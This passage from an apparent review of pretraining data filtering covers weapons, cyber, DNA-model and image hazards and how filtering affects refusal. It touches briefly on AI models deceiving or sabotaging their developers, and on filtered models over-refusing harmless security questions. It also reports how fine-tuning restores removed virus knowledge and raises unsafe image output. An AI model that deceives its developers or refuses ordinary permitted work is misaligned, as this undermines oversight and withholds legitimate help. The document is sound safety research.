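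There is less evidence about Claude Opus 4. A participant in the discussion of Wei's post wrote that Anthropic had applied some filtering for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to that model, hoping to keep it below the company's threshold for stronger protections. According to the participant, the finished model wasn't conclusively below that threshold. This would fit Wei's view that narrow filtering has limited effects, but the account is second-hand and doesn't cover refusals.

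Many technical reports describe filtering that doesn't target weapons knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes both filtered pretraining data and a separate round of safety training, but the filter targeted sexual content and personal data. The developers say that detection of individual harms will come in future versions. We can't learn anything from such a model about refusals after biothreat filtering. One researcher told Fortune that companies also tend to keep pretraining details secret, partly to protect themselves from competitors and partly because of copyright.

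Better disclosure alone wouldn't be enough, because none of these models has an unfiltered twin, a copy with the same design and refusal training that differs only in its pretraining data. Without one, we can't tell from a refusal rate whether filtering strengthened or weakened refusals. For example, gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1% of the hazardous prompts. Filtering weakened its refusals if an unfiltered twin would have refused 60%, but strengthened them if the twin would have refused 30%.

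Comparing different models doesn't show whether filtering affects refusal, since even GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b, which used the same filters, had very different refusal rates. Collecting more models wouldn't help much, because the companies that filter for weapons knowledge may also put the most work into refusal training. Filtered models would then look better at refusing even if the filter did nothing.

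Making a full twin of a frontier model would require pretraining twice, but O'Brien's two-version proposal would produce a cheaper approximation as a by-product. A developer could give both versions identical refusal training and compare how often they refuse hazardous and benign virology questions. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could make the second version reasonably efficiently by training the removed material back in, because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in pretraining. Unlike a full twin, the second version would have learned the removed virology late and had some extra training.

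GRAM offers another way to approximate a filtered model, since one pretraining run produces a model with a virology module that the developer can switch on or off. But a model with the module switched off isn't quite the same as a filtered one, because it was still trained on virology text. In the 800-million-weight experiments, the shared part of the network also learned from about half of the batches on dual-use subjects. The model might therefore still recognize pathogen names, as the loss-masked model still recognized medical words. The loss-masked model refused no more often than its baseline. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether instruction tuning and similar training would strengthen or weaken the separation between the modules and the rest of the model.

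## Chemical, nuclear, cyber and other hazards

Biothreat knowledge is well suited to pretraining filtering. Its vocabulary is distinctive, so O'Brien and colleagues could find most of it with a blocklist. It is concentrated in few documents, so even their narrowest filter had a substantial effect. Researchers also already have a benchmark for it, WMDP-Bio, and a labelled collection of hazardous papers (a "forget set").

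Few other hazards have all three advantages. Several entries in this table are rough judgements because nobody seems to have measured how concentrated most of these subjects are.

| Hazard | Distinctive vocabulary? | Concentrated in few documents? | Ready test and labelled data? | Refusal measured after filtering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreats | Yes | Yes | Both | Only without an unfiltered baseline |
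| Chemical weapons | Partly, but shared with industry and medicine | Probably | Test questions | Apparently not |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Mostly, but shared with power generation and medicine | Probably | Only general physics papers | Apparently not |
| Cyberattacks | No, mostly shared with programming | No | Both, but some test questions are harmless | Apparently not |
| Viral DNA, in models of DNA | No words, but database entries name the species | Yes | Both | These models can't refuse |
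| Unsafe images | Some kinds are easy to recognise | No | Automatic image classifiers | Apparently not |

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Anthropic's filter covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but Chen and colleagues report a single score for the harmful questions. They took those questions from WMDP, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to Lee and colleagues, and has no section on nuclear or radiological weapons. The filter presumably removed some text about these weapons, but the 33% reduction is no evidence that this changed what the model knew.

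The pooled score also doesn't separate biology from chemistry. If half the questions covered each subject, the reported result could come from a fall of 2.9 points in both, or from a fall of 5.8 points in biology and no change in chemistry. The harmless science test combines the same two subjects, so its score might not reveal a loss of ordinary chemistry either.

Chemistry may be harder to filter than biology because much of the skill needed to make a toxic chemical is ordinary synthesis, which a useful model should be able to explain to a chemist. Jerry Wei gave the loss of useful chemistry as one of the reasons Anthropic decided not to rely on filtering.

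Roland and colleagues appear to have published the only test of a pretraining filter for nuclear physics. They trained models with 800 million weights on about 16 billion tokens, of which 40 million came from nuclear physics papers in a US Department of Energy repository and the online archive arXiv. The filtered models never saw those papers and were worse at predicting similar ones.

This was an easy version of filtering because the researchers labelled text by its source and didn't need a classifier to find the nuclear papers. Any nuclear physics on the educational web pages stayed in the training data. The papers covered the field in general rather than weapons, and the main results average over all the removed subjects.

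Roland and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge with about half a million tokens of fine-tuning on each subject. Larger filtered models recovered less than smaller ones. Part of that trend comes from the test's design, because half a million tokens is much smaller relative to a large model's pretraining than to a small model's.

Nobody seems to have measured how models refuse chemical, radiological or nuclear requests after their pretraining data has been filtered. OpenAI's gpt-oss models had both a CBRN filter and refusal training, but their BioTIER refusal rates cover only biology. If filtered models mostly refuse what looks unfamiliar, they could fail to refuse some nuclear requests, because words like "plutonium" and "warhead" are common in news and history and would stay familiar after a filter had removed the physics.

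### Cyberattacks

Attacking a computer system takes many of the same skills as building one. In one common kind of attack, the attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside memory for, so that the excess overwrites something important. An attacker looking for this kind of flaw and a programmer fixing it both have to understand how programs use memory, and both can learn that from the same textbook chapter.

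The keywords that Lee and colleagues used to identify practical attack text overlap with the vocabulary of ordinary programming. Some, such as "rootkit" and "backdoor", clearly relate to attacks, but others are basic processor instructions such as "mov" and "push", or terms such as "printf" and "malloc", which appear in beginners' C programs. Lee and colleagues used the list to score how hazardous sentences are, which is reasonable. If it were used as a blocklist with the EleutherAI team's two-term rule, it would discard a large share of teaching material on C.

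The standard test has a similar problem. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which tests a method for removing knowledge from finished models, includes a human review of 128 questions from the cybersecurity part of WMDP. The reviewers judged 20 of them harmless, including one about the command that changes a file's permissions and another about compressing files. The model under test started at 58%. If it lost all its dangerous knowledge and kept its ordinary computing knowledge, its expected score would be

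(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) ÷ 128 ≈ 30%

Under the formula Anthropic used for its headline figure, a fall from 58% to 30% counts as a reduction of only about 85%, even though no dangerous knowledge is left. A filter that pushed the score down to 25% would probably also have damaged ordinary computing knowledge.

Roland and colleagues filtered cybersecurity out of pretraining by removing arXiv papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. This took out about 40 million tokens of training data for the 800-million-weight models, but 2.4 billion tokens of computer code remained. They measured success by how badly the filtered models predicted security papers. That is a poor measure of attack skill, because a model that reads and tests code well might find a flaw without having read any papers about attacks.

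Reviews of the field disagree about how promising data filtering is for limiting knowledge of cyberattacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes knowledge of both cyberattacks and biological attacks among what pretraining data methods can limit. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, which is closely tied to defence. The second view fits the evidence better, since the one published filter left nearly all the programming knowledge in place and nobody tested whether the models could still carry out cyberattacks.

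Lee and colleagues provide the closest evidence on refusal, although their experiment involved no filtered pretraining. They applied their marker method to cybersecurity in Qwen2.5-14B. The extra pretraining used 849 hazardous documents, and they placed the marker in front of 34.9% of the sentences. The fine-tuning data contained 2,000 refusals, compared with 500 in the main biology experiment.

They also had to add 4,173 documents and 2,979 questions of harmless security material, a step they hadn't needed in biology. They said this was because benign and hazardous knowledge are closer together in security, so a model is prone to over-refuse without the extra material. With it, the method kept more accuracy on a computer security exam than competing methods at the same level of accuracy on hazardous material, over the range it covered.

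The result is encouraging for selective behaviour in cybersecurity, but it comes from one model, and the accuracy scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers. A developer could train a filtered model in the same way on harmless security questions, but this would help only if the filter had left the model enough security knowledge to give useful answers.

### Models of DNA and proteins

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of human language. Evo 2, an open model, was trained to predict the next letter in a strand of DNA. To reduce the risk of misuse, its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from the training data. This filter should be easy to build, since sequence databases record which organism each entry comes from.

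In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how robust that filter was, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 and a set of tests called BioRiskEval.

In the first test, they fine-tuned the model on a group of related viruses but left out one species. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, the model predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. An attacker would therefore not need data on every virus.

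The shortcut worked less well when the researchers held back a whole genus, the level above species. In one virus family, 1,000 steps improved predictions by only about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement.

The second test measured how well the model could predict a mutation's effect on a virus, using the rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements. The original model scored 0.034, which seemed to confirm that the filter had worked. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps raised this to 0.164, close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers hadn't filtered out these viruses.

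Without fine-tuning, a linear probe on the original model's hidden layers reached 0.159, so the model already contained some of the relevant information, even though its ordinary output didn't show it. In a third test, a probe trained on only 37 flu strains predicted how deadly other strains were to mice, with a correlation of 0.46.

The probes may overestimate this hidden knowledge because they are themselves trained on labelled virus data. Wei and colleagues checked for this by running the same probes on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that wasn't trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 beat it by 53% on mutations and 77% on deadliness, which implies Llama scored roughly 0.10 and 0.26. A good part of each result therefore doesn't depend on what Evo 2 learned from genomes.

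The abilities are also weak in absolute terms. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a plain-language account of the work, Wei, Siegel and Henderson call a correlation of around 0.2 far too low for reliable malicious use and note that the deadliness test covered only influenza A. ESM 2, the unfiltered alternative, scored similarly on mutations, so it was weak at that task too.

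Still, the filter gave less protection than its clean labels would suggest. This is probably because viruses use the same genetic code as everything else and have to work inside their hosts' cells, so a model can learn a lot about them from other genomes. Virology text is easier to separate from other text, because a document on gardening, for example, contains almost nothing about how viruses work.

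These models have no way to refuse a request. A user gives Evo 2 a stretch of DNA, without stating a request in words, and gets back more DNA or a score. A company that hosts such a model can screen the sequences going in and out, but anyone who downloads the weights can skip the screening. The training data filter therefore has to provide nearly all the protection when the weights are open.

### Images

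Image generators give the clearest example of unsafe output after thorough filtering. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on collections with different numbers of unsafe images, including nudity, violence, hate, self-harm and weapons. They gave each trained model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them written to elicit unsafe images, and used an automatic classifier to judge the results.

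| Training images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, none flagged by any of four classifiers | 13.6% |
| Synthetic, none flagged by the main classifier | 16.6% |
| Real web images, none flagged by the main classifier | 23.1% |
| Synthetic, unfiltered (1.2% flagged) | 20.6% |
| Synthetic, with extra copies of unsafe images (9.6% flagged) | 26.4% |

Filtering lowered the rate only from 20.6% to 16.6%. Switching from synthetic to real images raised it by more than four points. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, every model produced unsafe images about 1% of the time, so filtering mattered only when someone was trying to get an unsafe image.

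Unsafe images that the filter missed are unlikely to explain the remaining unsafe outputs. In the main filtered set, only 1.0% of images were flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers. Friedrich and colleagues suggest instead that the model combines harmless elements into something unsafe. A model that has learned to draw knives, people and red liquid separately may be able to draw a stabbing. The filtered models in MedSafetyWorld combined facts about drugs in a similar way.

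Filtering had the clearest effect on nudity and sexual content. The rates for hate and self-harm barely changed with the share of unsafe training images. The proposed explanation is that a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, but context determines whether a scene is hateful. This resembles the distinction between knowledge and propensity in language models.

Fine-tuning undid much of the benefit. The researchers trained every model further on a small set of attractive images that the four classifiers had judged safe. The cleanest model's unsafe rate rose by 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%, while the rates of the other large-scale models rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points. The cleanest model remained the safest, but its lead over the most contaminated one shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

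Benign fine-tuning also weakened the safety of Maini and colleagues' language models, probably by eroding their refusals. The image models had no refusals, and Friedrich and colleagues think that fine-tuning instead made those models better at drawing, including at drawing unsafe things.

The study doesn't measure refusal, since these models produce an image for every prompt. It includes a second safeguard, a safety-trained version of CLIP, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the image model. Replacing ordinary CLIP with this version reduced unsafe outputs from 14.7% to 9.6% in models trained on filtered images and from 18.5% to 13.0% in models trained on unfiltered ones, so it worked about equally well in both. This is only a loose parallel to refusal training. The study used a ready-made CLIP that filtering the images couldn't affect, whereas the results of refusal training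 can depend on what the model learned in pretraining.

### Broad fields and narrow behaviours

Bengio and colleagues judge in the International AI Safety Report that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively when it targets broad domains of knowledge than when it targets narrower behaviours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes a similar view, contrasting complex fields of science and engineering with simpler tendencies such as toxicity.

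Both reviews rely heavily on the EleutherAI team's biology experiments for the favourable half of the comparison, so they are less independent than they look, and the rule comes largely from one subject. The rule summarises the language-model results well, but it is an unreliable guide to untested hazards.

Breadth may not be enough for filtering to work. Cybersecurity is a broad technical field, so filtering should work according to the rule, but removing the relevant skills would also mean removing a lot of programming. How easily a developer can separate the hazardous material from what the model needs for other work probably matters at least as much. *Open Technical Problems* classes the Evo 2 result as a failure on a niche science topic, but the viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi seem too broad a category to call niche. Their overlap with the rest of biology explains the result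 better.

Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers or sabotage their work, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. Removing the papers might keep a model from learning particular strategies, but the inclination to deceive could come from many other kinds of text. Refusal training would be little help, because the model might misbehave without any user asking it to.

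If wider filters also lead to more over-refusal, the filtered model could over-refuse most on the subjects where filtering removes knowledge most reliably. No experiment has compared subjects to test this.
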